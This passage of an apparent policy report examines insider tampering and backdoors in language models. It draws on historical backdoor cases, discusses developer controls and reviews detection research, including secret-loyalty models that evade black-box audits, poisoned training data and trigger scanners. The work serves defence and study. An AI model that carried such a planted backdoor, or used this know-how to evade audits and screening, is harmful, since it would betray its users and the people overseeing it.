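The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested* announced charges in 2024 against a Google engineer accused of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Like the Twitter informants, he took information from the company but did not alter its products.

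### Juniper, SolarWinds and xz Utils

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its firewalls. One change, made in 2012, allowed whoever was behind it to decrypt customers' private connections. A later change added a master password. The 2012 change had gone undetected for more than three years.

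The 2012 change to Juniper's ScreenOS is the closest known parallel to a backdoor in a model's weights. ScreenOS used an algorithm called Dual EC to produce the random numbers that encryption depends on. The algorithm's security rests partly on a long fixed number, and anyone who chooses that number in a certain way holds a secret that lets them predict the output. The intruder replaced Juniper's number with another. Both look random, so a reviewer can see that the number has changed but can't tell by reading it whether somebody holds such a secret. Reviewers of model weights face the same problem with far more numbers.

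Juniper has never publicly said who made the changes. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that investigators had linked them to a hacking group associated with the Chinese government. It is not publicly known whether an employee helped. This makes little difference to a customer, because an outsider with an employee's access can make the same changes.

In 2019, intruders broke into the systems of SolarWinds, an American company that sells network management software, with no known help from an insider. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service. When SolarWinds began turning its source code into a finished product, the intruders' program swapped in one altered file and put the original back afterwards, so developers who read the source code saw nothing wrong. From March 2020, up to 18,000 customers installed an infected update that carried the company's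 genuine digital signature.

The security firm FireEye, one of these customers, found the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own systems. Someone who swapped a model at the final upload would similarly get past checks on training data.

The xz Utils case is the best example of a placed agent, although it involved volunteers rather than a company. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to xz Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems include. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, pressured its overworked maintainer to accept more help. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions. One of them, in February 2024, contained a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key take control of many servers.

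About five weeks later, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to xz Utils and found the backdoor before it had spread beyond test versions of the main Linux systems. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, but many researchers suspect a state was behind the operation because it was carried out so patiently.

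Freund was lucky as well as skilled. A backdoor in a language model's weights would not cause the kind of delay he noticed, because the model does the same amount of arithmetic for each word with or without it. He could also read the suspicious code once he knew where to look.

### Workers hired under false names

North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in foreign jobs under stolen or borrowed identities, mostly to earn wages for the government. In one American case, a woman in Arizona kept company laptops at her home so that workers abroad appeared to be in the United States. The scheme ran for about three years and affected more than 300 companies, including some of the country's largest. A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in 2025, but American authorities could not reach the workers themselves.

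KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms to recognise deception, hired one of these workers in 2024. He passed four video interviews and a background check using a stolen identity and a photograph altered by AI. The company's security staff noticed malicious software on his laptop almost as soon as he received it and cut off his access within about half an hour. Monitoring caught him after vetting had failed, but he was easy to detect because he did something conspicuous on his first day.

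US prosecutors have also alleged that a North Korean scheme gained access in 2024 to a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. None of these workers is known to have tampered with a model. But the cases show that a state can get its people hired by many companies at once, and that a developer may not know whom it employs despite its commercial interest in knowing.

### When owners or managers took part

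The Crypto AG case is often cited alongside these, but it involves a different problem. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. In 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines. German intelligence sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

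Most of the staff at Crypto AG did not know about the backdoor. Some engineers noticed that the ciphers were weaker than they should be, and the company fired one who had improved a customer's machines without permission. Because management was hiding the backdoor from employees, stronger controls on employees would have protected it. Commercial deterrence failed because the owners valued intelligence more than the business. Several governments grew suspicious and suspended their purchases after Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992, but Crypto AG stayed in business for another quarter of a century.

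RSA, an American security company, is a more doubtful case. Reuters reported in 2013 that it had accepted 10 million dollars from the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to make Dual EC the default in a widely used toolkit. According to Reuters, this was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the year before. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products. But two Microsoft researchers had publicly warned in 2007 that whoever chose the algorithm's constants might be able to predict its output, and RSA kept Dual EC as the default for another six years.

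If RSA's denial is true, its managers approved the change without understanding it, which puts the case somewhere between a management backdoor and an infiltration. Juniper's case also has elements of both. The company chose to include Dual EC, a decision Bloomberg attributed to the wishes of the US Defense Department, and the unknown intruder, who may have worked for a foreign intelligence service, then exploited it.

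Crypto AG and perhaps RSA are therefore evidence against the claim that the owners and managers of a sensible company would never plant a backdoor. They don't show how well a company that wants to sell honest products can protect them from its own staff.

### What happened to the culprits and the companies

| Case | Time before discovery | Who noticed | Known punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Probably weeks | Its own engineers | Dismissal and a lawsuit |
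| Grok's instructions, May 2025 | About a day | Users | None made public |
| OpenAI recorder | Days or weeks | A security sweep | Dismissal, with a trial pending |
| Twitter | About a year | Intelligence officials | Prison for one man, while the other fled |
| Juniper | More than three years | An internal code review | None |
| SolarWinds | Nine months after the first infected update | A customer | Sanctions on Russia, but no arrests |
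| xz Utils | Five weeks after release | An engineer, by chance | None |

Nobody is known to have gone to prison for any of the three backdoors in the table. A state was probably behind each one, and the people responsible either stayed abroad or never revealed who they were. The people punished in other cases, at ByteDance, OpenAI and Twitter, lived where a court could reach them and used their own accounts or appeared on camera. Three backdoors are too few to estimate how often investigators can trace one to a person, but these three give no reason to expect success.

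The companies also suffered less than the deterrence argument predicts. Juniper's revenue rose slightly in the year after it announced the backdoor. SolarWinds lost around 40 percent of its market value within days and spent years in litigation, but most of its customers stayed, and an investment firm bought it in 2025 for about $4.4 billion. Twitter and ByteDance suffered no publicly visible commercial damage.

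One explanation is that customers treated these companies as victims. They might be far harsher on a company that had planted a backdoor on purpose. Commercial deterrence would then still discourage management from planting backdoors, but it would do less to stop anyone else, because a company that expects forgiveness for what an infiltrator did has less reason to look for one. In the inspection game described earlier, the planting rate is inversely proportional to the expected cost of a scandal. With inspection and later discovery each at 50 percent, reducing that cost from 1 billion dollars to 100 million raises the planting rate from 2 to 20 percent.

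A Chinese developer probably can't count on the same forgiveness from Western customers. As Nathan Lambert observed, many companies already rule out Qwen and DeepSeek just because they are Chinese, and few American officials would believe a Chinese company that blamed a rogue engineer. Such a developer may have more reason to police its staff than Juniper had. Customers in other markets could be more lenient. But switching to another open-weight model is easier than replacing a network of firewalls, so forgiveness is harder for any model developer to rely on.

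### From these cases to a backdoor in weights

All the companies had commercial reasons to keep intruders out, including some that sold security, such as Juniper, which made firewalls, and KnowBe4, which trained people to spot impostors. A developer's fear of loss is therefore not enough to show that nobody has tampered with its model.

The cases do not show how often tampering happens. They come from several decades and an industry with millions of employees, nearly all of whom never tampered with anything. Companies must also have turned away or caught many would-be infiltrators without announcing it. Estimating the risk at a particular developer would require knowing how many attempts there were, and nobody outside the intelligence services has even a rough figure.

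Every element of an insider backdoor has appeared in some known case. The ByteDance intern allegedly interfered with training from the inside, Saudi officials recruited Twitter's staff, and the xz attacker spent two years gaining trust to change a product. But no known case combines these elements at an AI developer. Such a case may be only a matter of time, or the combination may be harder or less attractive than it looks. Both possibilities deserve some weight.

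Stolen documents are useful to an intelligence service at once, whereas a model backdoor has to survive further training, reach the right customers and still work when the service wants it. A service with one good source inside a developer may not want to risk that person on something so uncertain. The same reasoning applies to software, but it didn't prevent the operations against SolarWinds and xz Utils.

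Timing may explain part of the gap in the record. Few organisations let language models write important code or operate their computers before about 2024, so until then a backdoor in a model would have been of little use to an intelligence service. Juniper's engineers needed more than three years to find a change in code they could read. If a backdoor planted in a model in 2025 took as long to find, nobody would discover it until at least 2028.

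### Cases nobody has found

The known cases are also a biased sample, because some kinds of tampering are much easier to notice than others. Colleagues notice when training runs fail, and users notice when a chatbot answers questions about baseball with remarks on South Africa, but a backdoor that works as intended attracts no attention until someone uses it.

A simple calculation shows how much a clean record across the whole industry can rule out. Let *q* be the chance that any one planted backdoor would have become public by now. If insiders had planted *n* of them, the chance that none had come to light would be

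(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q*, the chance that a backdoor becomes publicly known, is 50 percent, ten backdoors would almost certainly have produced at least one public case, since the chance of none is about 0.1 percent. If *q* is 5 percent, the chance of none is about 60 percent, and it would take 59 backdoors to bring it below 5 percent. At that lower rate, the public record rules out widespread tampering but is compatible with a handful of successful operations.

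The formula treats each discovery as independent. But a new detection method would probably expose several similar backdoors at once, and they would all stay hidden until somebody invents it. A long period without discoveries is therefore more likely than the formula implies.

Nobody knows the value of *q*, but the software cases give some idea. Investigators at Juniper, SolarWinds and xz Utils could all confirm their suspicions by reading code, which is impossible with weights, so *q* is probably lower for models. FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor because the intruders had used it. A heavily used backdoor is more likely to be discovered than one nobody has activated, so the clean record is better evidence against large-scale harm than against hidden backdoors in general. It is weaker evidence against harm from a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the victim may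 find the flaw, take it for an ordinary mistake and never suspect the model.

Disclosure also differs between companies and countries. US prosecutors published the accusations in the Twitter, Google and OpenAI cases, whereas ByteDance confirmed its intern's dismissal only after rumours had spread. More of the known cases come from American companies than from Chinese ones, but this is probably because American courts and newspapers publish more, so it is poor evidence of which country's developers infiltrators have reached.

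## Examining the developer's controls over staff and suppliers

A customer can't learn from the public record whether infiltrators have reached a particular developer, but can ask how hard the developer makes it for one person to change a model unnoticed. A company's fear of loss restrains its staff only if the company pays for controls that make such changes hard, and each control stops only some people.

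### Who can change the data, the grading code and the weights

An assessor would start by counting the people and automated accounts that can alter the training data, the grading code or the stored weights. Reading a model's weights is enough to steal them, but planting a backdoor requires permission to change something. A developer may let only a dozen people copy its weights while hundreds can edit its post-training data.

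Developers can grant access by role or, more strictly, for a single task. Either approach stops staff on other teams, most contractors and an intruder with an ordinary employee's password, but not an engineer whose job is to change training data. People also accumulate permissions as they move between teams, and somebody has to administer the system. Banerjee and Aarne suggest splitting the data filters among several teams so that few insiders understand all of them, though they concede that this slows the work and gives more power to the few who do.

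An ordinary software flaw can defeat access limits. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic used such a flaw to obtain a key to its models, then used the models outside their assigned work. This route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outsider's tip. The contractors could use the models but did not gain access to the weights.

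### Approval by a second person

Multi-party authorisation requires someone else to approve a change before it takes effect. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for changes to datasets and data filters, and for deploying a new model. A lone insider then needs an accomplice, a careless colleague or a change that looks harmless.

Suppose 200 people have access and each has a 0.1 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are honest is 0.999^200, or about 82 percent, so the chance of at least one corrupt person is about 18 percent. The chance of exactly one is 200 × 0.001 × 0.999^199, or 16.4 percent. That leaves about a 1.75 percent chance of two or more, roughly a tenth of the chance of at least one.

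| People with access | Chance that each is corrupt | At least one corrupt | At least two corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1 percent | 18 percent | 1.75 percent |
| 20 | 0.1 percent | 2 percent | 0.02 percent |
| 200 | 1 percent | 87 percent | 60 percent |

Cutting access from 200 people to 20 helps about as much as requiring a second approval, and doing both reduces the risk to about one in 5,000. The 0.1 percent rate of willing insiders is a pessimistic assumption. If only 1 percent of developers had a willing insider, as in the earlier inspection game, and each gave access to 200 people, about one person in 20,000 would be willing. The last row might suit a developer that an intelligence service has targeted for years.

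The calculation fails if one person's corruption makes another's more likely. A service that has recruited one engineer and learns of the approval rule will look for a second, and the first can tell it which colleagues are in debt. If the service finds a partner for a lone recruit half the time, the chance of a corrupt pair rises from 1.75 to about 10 percent. The service could also steal two passwords without corrupting any employee.

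Authors who choose their own reviewers can pick an accomplice. If software instead assigns one of the other 199 people at random, an author with one accomplice has only a 0.5 percent chance of getting that person as the reviewer for a given change. This protection disappears if the author can still edit the change after learning who will review it.

Careless approval can undo nearly all of the gain from requiring a second approval. If reviewers approve half of all changes without reading them, a lone insider who tries three times has an 87.5 percent chance of succeeding, assuming each rejected change looks like an honest mistake. The risk from a lone insider is then about 16 percent, compared with 18 percent without a second approval.

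In 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the tasks and graders used in reinforcement learning, faster than it could vet them. Human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Nothing suggests that anyone planted these flaws, but the same overloaded reviewers would have had to catch a tampered grader.

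A second person's approval offers more protection for code and the release of weights than for training examples, because even careful reviewers may see nothing wrong with poisoned examples. For instance, a Qwen model learned to answer in German from lists of numbers that contained no German.

### Logs and provenance records

A tamper-evident log records who changed what and reveals any later changes to the record. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, which is a checksum that in practice nobody can match with different data. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An administrator who controls the whole log could rebuild the later entries, so the developer should also keep a copy on write-once storage that the administrator can't reach.

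Such a log deters employees who fear being traced, but not an agent who will be abroad by the time they are traced or who uses a colleague's account. Logging can also stop without anyone noticing. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, on Anthropic's platforms for contractor feedback, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking of dangerous biological content and the recording of flagged conversations. That system recorded conversations rather than changes to data, but an assessor could reasonably ask any developer when somebody last checked that its logs were working.

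Provenance records extend the same idea to training data. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record the address and date of each web page, the model that wrote each synthetic example, and every later filter or edit. Recording which model wrote an example matters because a model can pass on a trait through harmless-looking text, though usually only to another model built from the same base.

Provenance records mainly deter suppliers and freelancers who rely on anonymity. They also help investigators find other data from the same person. But the developer may have to trust the supplier about who wrote an example, and methods for suppliers to prove authorship still need research, according to Banerjee and Aarne. A batch can also be poisoned even if its provenance record is accurate.

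Developers therefore screen the data as well. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found in Anthropic's *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful training data can pass safety screening. Screening is also difficult because the datasets are so large. The 250 documents used to plant a simple backdoor in the 2025 experiment came to about 287,000 tokens. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that a filter that catches 99.9 percent of poisoned text would force an attacker to plant 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.0003 percent of a training set of 100 trillion. An employee who can add text after the filter doesn't need to plant the extra tokens.

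An insider could also weaken the filter itself. To catch this, developers can plant samples that the filter should remove and check whether it does. Banerjee and Aarne call this canary testing. It works best if the people who maintain the filter don't know which samples were planted.

Banerjee suggests that a developer could run its entire stored dataset through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, if it knows that nobody has altered the data since training. This could expose both a backdoor and its trigger. It would take a lot of computing, and the developer might need to know what misbehaviour to look for. It would also miss a trigger that never appears in the data, as with the inductive backdoors described earlier.

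### Signed checkpoints and a published hash

A developer signs a checkpoint by computing the file's hash and using a secret key to generate a signature from it. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file is the one the key's holder approved. Before each stage of training, the developer should check the signature on the file from the previous stage. At release, someone other than the uploader should publish the approved copy's hash where the uploader can't edit it.

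This control stops a storage administrator who edits a saved file, an employee who uploads a different model, and an intruder who takes over the download page. It is also one of the few controls that customers can partly check themselves, by computing the hash of the file they downloaded.

A signature does not show that a model is clean, because a file that was backdoored before the developer signed it will still have a genuine signature, as the infected SolarWinds update did. Checks are also hard to run during a training stage, because the weights change at every step, leaving no fixed copy to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to save a full record of each step, but expect storage to become a bottleneck. Customers who use a compressed version of a model can't compare its hash with the original's, so they have to trust whoever compressed it or compress the original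 themselves.

Developers may also have the records and never look at them. Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if companies in a hurry skip such checks.

### Vetting staff and suppliers

Background checks work best against applicants who lie about who they are or have a suspicious past. They can miss a well-made false identity, as KnowBe4 discovered, and they can't detect someone whom an intelligence service recruits two years after they are hired. Developers therefore also need ways to detect problems after hiring. Delaney and colleagues include a confidential channel for employees who think somebody is targeting them. This could help an engineer who is being blackmailed and would rather not cooperate, but it would help less in a country where telling an employer about an intelligence officer's request may be a crime.

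Vetting is weakest among contractors. Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human-feedback platforms during the eleven-month gap. Outside vendors vetted them, and many of those vendors had weak screening. Anthropic has since written that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026. Anthropic was worried about biological weapons, but a person who wanted to poison feedback data would have faced the same screening. At the illustrative rate of 0.1 percent, about 50 of the 50,000 people would be corrupt.

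No vetting system will reliably find all 50, so it makes more sense to limit what each contractor can do. In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, 600 poisoned examples planted a trait, while 100 mostly failed to. Capping how many examples each contractor can add to a dataset could therefore help, unless a contractor works under several names.

### Rules that bind executives

A developer can stop executives from overriding its controls by enforcing them in software, so that even the chief executive's account can't skip an approval. If the company needs an emergency override, the software could require the head of security's approval and automatically notify the board. The approver should not report to the person asking, because few employees will refuse their own boss.

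An assessor should also ask whether a rule is enforced technically or is only a policy. According to xAI, whoever changed Grok's instructions in May 2025 got around an existing review process.

These rules can stop an executive acting alone, but not one who can replace the head of security or who controls the board. They do not protect against a whole management team that wants the backdoor, or against a government working through that team.

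### RAND's security levels

The best-known scale for judging such controls comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for which the American research institute RAND interviewed 32 experts. The report defines five security levels based on the attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures against insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access limits and security training |
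| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Insiders are outside the threat model |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | An insider-threat programme, multi-party authorisation and fewer people with access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Occasional integrity tests of employees and vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access to the weights for everyone |

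A developer at SL2 may therefore have good passwords, encryption and outside security reviews but little protection against its own staff. RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 covers disgruntled employees, but stopping an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service presumably requires SL4 or SL5. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024.

The experts disagreed about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some said a model cannot be secure unless the number is in the low tens. Others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The earlier table supports the first group's view if approvals are careless, because a second signature then adds little and the number of people matters most.

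RAND's scale covers only the theft and copying of weights. RAND left tampering for others to study, and saw no value in securing copies of a model that anyone can download. A developer could therefore meet a high level while hundreds of people can still edit its post-training data. A later RAND report extends the scale to research insights, but the aim is again to keep them secret. Banerjee and Aarne want the US standards agency NIST to add protections against tampering to the top three levels, starting with SL3, which is meant to stop attackers with up to $1 million and about ten skilled people.

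### What developers report now

Anthropic has published an unusual amount on its internal controls. Since April 2026 it has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. An automated reviewer checks changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. Anthropic also froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments and required each one it repaired to pass a new review.

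These controls are relevant, but Anthropic did not say how many accounts remain or how many people can change training data. It adopted the controls mainly because of outside attackers, faulty environments and its own increasingly capable AI agents. An access limit restrains a corrupt employee even if it was adopted for another reason, but a monitor designed to detect misbehaving AI agents may miss a corrupt employee. OpenAI's public account, which includes a statement about separate repositories for sensitive work, is less detailed.

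In 2024 Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, and 15 other companies, including OpenAI, Mistral and xAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They promised to invest in safeguards against insiders who might steal unreleased weights. The pledge concerns theft and does not describe any company's actual controls.

A 2024 technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, covers generative AI services for the Chinese public. It requires providers to have different people label and review data within the same task, which is a form of two-person approval. Providers must also manually check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data. This check is mainly meant to find banned content and would do little against a backdoor. If 250 of a billion documents were poisoned, a sample of 4,000 would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any of them.

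Laws and business customs affect how much a company publishes, so a lack of published information is weak evidence about a developer's controls. A large customer can ask the developer directly, whether the developer is in Hangzhou, Paris or San Francisco, and give no credit for controls the developer won't describe.

### Evidence for regulators

Delaney and colleagues list what a developer could give a regulator about insiders:

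- background checks for high-risk roles, and the number of people flagged as possible risks
- the rules for access to internal models, with approximate numbers of employees and contractors at each level
- how the company logs and monitors use of its models, and which sensitive operations need several people's approval
- past security violations and breaches, and how the company responded
- tests in which someone plays a malicious insider, including one with a foreign intelligence service's help

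The tests are probably the most informative item, because a control that looks sound on paper can fail in practice. To test whether the controls would catch a backdoor, a trusted employee could try to get a harmless but recognisable change into a copy of the training system without telling the reviewers.

The list's access levels cover using a model, fine-tuning it and accessing its weights, but not changing the training data or the grading code. An assessor worried about backdoors would also want to know who can make those changes.

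Delaney and colleagues recommend that most of this information go to regulators in a confidential annex. An insider who knows which actions set off an alarm, or which teams have no second reviewer, can use that knowledge to avoid detection. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of security tests. Privacy and employment law may also limit what they can reveal about staff under suspicion.

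A developer should usually make public that a control exists, because monitoring deters staff only if they know about it. The developer can safely announce that every change to training data needs a second approval without explaining how it detects suspicious changes. An independent auditor could confirm that the rule works in practice.

The legal basis for demanding such evidence is uneven. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use of their models, but set no minimum standard. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must protect against insider threats and describe their security measures to the European AI Office. None of these rules gives customers access to the confidential material.

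### Proofs of training data

If a developer could prove which data produced a model, outsiders would have to rely less on its account. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed that the developer give a verifier the data in the order of use, the training code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier repeats a few stretches of training and checks that each one leads from one checkpoint to the next. Models also predict text slightly better just after training on it, which helps the verifier detect data that the developer has left out or made up. The experiments used language models of about a billion parameters or fewer.

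The method depends on repeatable training, but two untampered runs on the same data often produce slightly different weights, because chips add numbers in varying orders and the rounding errors build up. A verifier must therefore allow some difference, and a small edit within that margin might go undetected.

Training can be repeated exactly even for very large models. Google reported in 2022 that it could restart the training of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, from any checkpoint and get identical results, but it was repeating its own work on its own system. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, obtained identical results on three different types of chip, but with a language model of only 117 million parameters. Reinforcement learning is probably harder to repeat, because many machines generate attempts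 at different speeds. Banerjee and Aarne still list repeatable training as a subject for research.

The verifier also needs to see the data, which most developers keep secret. A developer could in principle use cryptography to prove that it trained a model as claimed, without revealing the data, but this takes a great deal of computation. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Large models have thousands of times as many parameters and train for many thousands of steps.

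A proof of training data would expose an insider who swapped a checkpoint or secretly trained on extra examples. But if an insider put poisoned examples into the official dataset, the proof would be valid, because the model did train on them, and someone would still have to find them.

### The cost in speed and who will pay it

These controls slow developers down. For its security effort in 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused most new product features and reassigned some researchers. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. If an engineer costs 500,000 dollars a year, 150 engineers cost about 19 million dollars for three months, not counting the delayed products. Second approvals and restricted access also take some of everyone's time indefinitely.

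Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will lead companies to fund this work. They contrast tampering with outages, which cost a company revenue directly. They want the US government to fund research, write voluntary standards and organise mock attacks on developers.

They are probably right about research into training-data proofs and poisoned data, because any competitor could use the results. Their case is weaker for basic controls. Anthropic's effort shows that a company will sometimes spend heavily on security even when no specific law requires it, and access limits meant to stop theft also make tampering harder. Open-weight developers have less reason to spend that money, because they plan to give the weights away.

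## Testing the released model for planted behaviour

Users of an open-weight model can question it, examine its internal workings, or compare it with related models, even though they can't check the developer's staff or data. If these tests reliably found backdoors, it would matter much less who had access during training.

### Questioning the model from outside

A black-box audit uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it can also be run on closed models. Auditors ask questions, stage situations and look for behaviour the developer didn't describe. But they will see a backdoor only if one of their prompts contains the trigger. If one prompt in a million contains it, they need about three million prompts for a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. Guessing a fixed string of five tokens is impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 such strings.

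Backdoors often respond to inexact versions of their triggers, which helps auditors. In the smallest model tested in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Larger models varied a lot in how much of the trigger they needed.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested audits on models with a secret loyalty. They trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage harmful acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only with certain users. The models did this in about 70 percent of the conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5 percent of similar ones that didn't.

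The auditors used five techniques. They asked the model about its loyalties, began its answer for it, began its private notes for it, had it continue raw text, and had it write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 responses per technique from each model at each level of auditor knowledge. Including those from the variants that Lamerton and Roger also trained, none of 3,150 responses revealed the loyalty when the auditors knew only that models can have hidden aims or secret loyalties, or even when they knew which condition activated it. Once the auditors knew which politician to ask about, the best technique succeeded 17 percent of the time on one model, and most did far worse.

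An automated auditor called Petri, which holds whole conversations with a model, did no better without the politician's name. When given full information, it drew out the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of its audits of the three models. But the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of audits before it was trained to be loyal. The audits used only ten prompts per technique, and a determined auditor would try thousands. The results still suggest that auditors need to know whom a model might be loyal to before they can find out whether it is loyal.

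Users know their own identity, so they can test whether it triggers a backdoor. The bank in the earlier example can request the same application under its own name and under other names, then compare the flaws. If the backdoor always leaves out an access check, a few dozen requests will show it. If it only raises the share of vulnerable applications from 59 to 70 percent, the gap Hirundo reported for Qwen3-Coder, the bank needs about 300 applications per name for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. The test also misses any trigger the bank doesn't think of, such as a date.

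### Looking inside the model

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the TrojAI programme from 2020 to develop ways of finding backdoors in finished models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when examiners have reference models to compare, but in large models the signs of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing and was arguably the more successful strategy.

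Neither strategy transferred easily from image models to text models. Detectors that worked on the former often failed on the latter, and adapting them took a lot of work. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved challenge because there are too many possible inputs to search and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

Less than two weeks after the date on that report, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner for language models that avoids searching every possible input. As *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes it, the scanner works in four steps:

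1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, under 510 different settings. The model often responds by repeating pieces of its training data, and poisoned examples come out more readily than clean ones.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this output.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs sharply from the normal one.
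4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes what the model does.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20 percent. The researchers had poisoned 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3.

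Microsoft warns that the scanner works best on triggers with one fixed response and may miss other kinds. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. This suggests that a trigger based on meaning leaks much less than a fixed string, though the test did not use the scanner's full procedure.

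Researchers disagree about whether an examiner must know what to look for. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that the search is impossible without that knowledge, because ordinary models contain countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, such as switching to Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:". The Microsoft scanner is a partial counterexample, since it searches for triggers without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. But its last step needs a rule for recognising bad behaviour, and its developers supplied one for fixed sentences and another for insecure code.

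Knowing the attacker's aim doesn't make the trigger easy to find either. Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models from base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, then searched for the triggers, already knowing the aim. Their best method recovered the planted trigger 42 percent of the time. Two other methods never did, because they kept finding different phrases that also made the model misbehave. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who also knew the bad behaviour in advance, tried to reconstruct triggers that depend on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

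A newer result makes weight analysis look promising again. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) describes a method that reads a fine-tuned model's weights without running it and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how suspicious it is. The top-ranked token belonged to the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The method also worked in 12 of 14 cases against one kind of evasion and 10 of 12 against another, but other kinds defeated it. Both models tested had fewer than 400 million parameters, and TrojAI's experience with large models is a reason not to expect the same success at full size.

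Examiners can also use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers the model computes internally while processing a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes could detect when known sleeper agents were about to misbehave. They ranked a triggered prompt as more suspicious than a normal one over 99 percent of the time, and some didn't need examples of the trigger. Such a probe can't find a backdoor before the trigger appears, so it is more useful as an alarm while the model is in use. Lamerton and Roger note that nobody knows whether probes would work on models trained to evade them.

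Most research on a model's internal activity begins with a trigger the researchers already know. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model whose makers had planted a harmless trigger, a Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. In similar experiments, *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, the internal features that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the response, so an examiner could find and disable such a feature and leave the backdoor working.

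### Comparing the model with its relatives

If an examiner has a clean earlier version of a model, they can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and study what changed. The best public trial of this approach is a contest that the trading firm Jane Street launched in February 2026. The firm had trained backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3 and a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model. zxsimon reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that contestants received the complete weights and that the organisers apparently used 20,000 chip-hours for the training.

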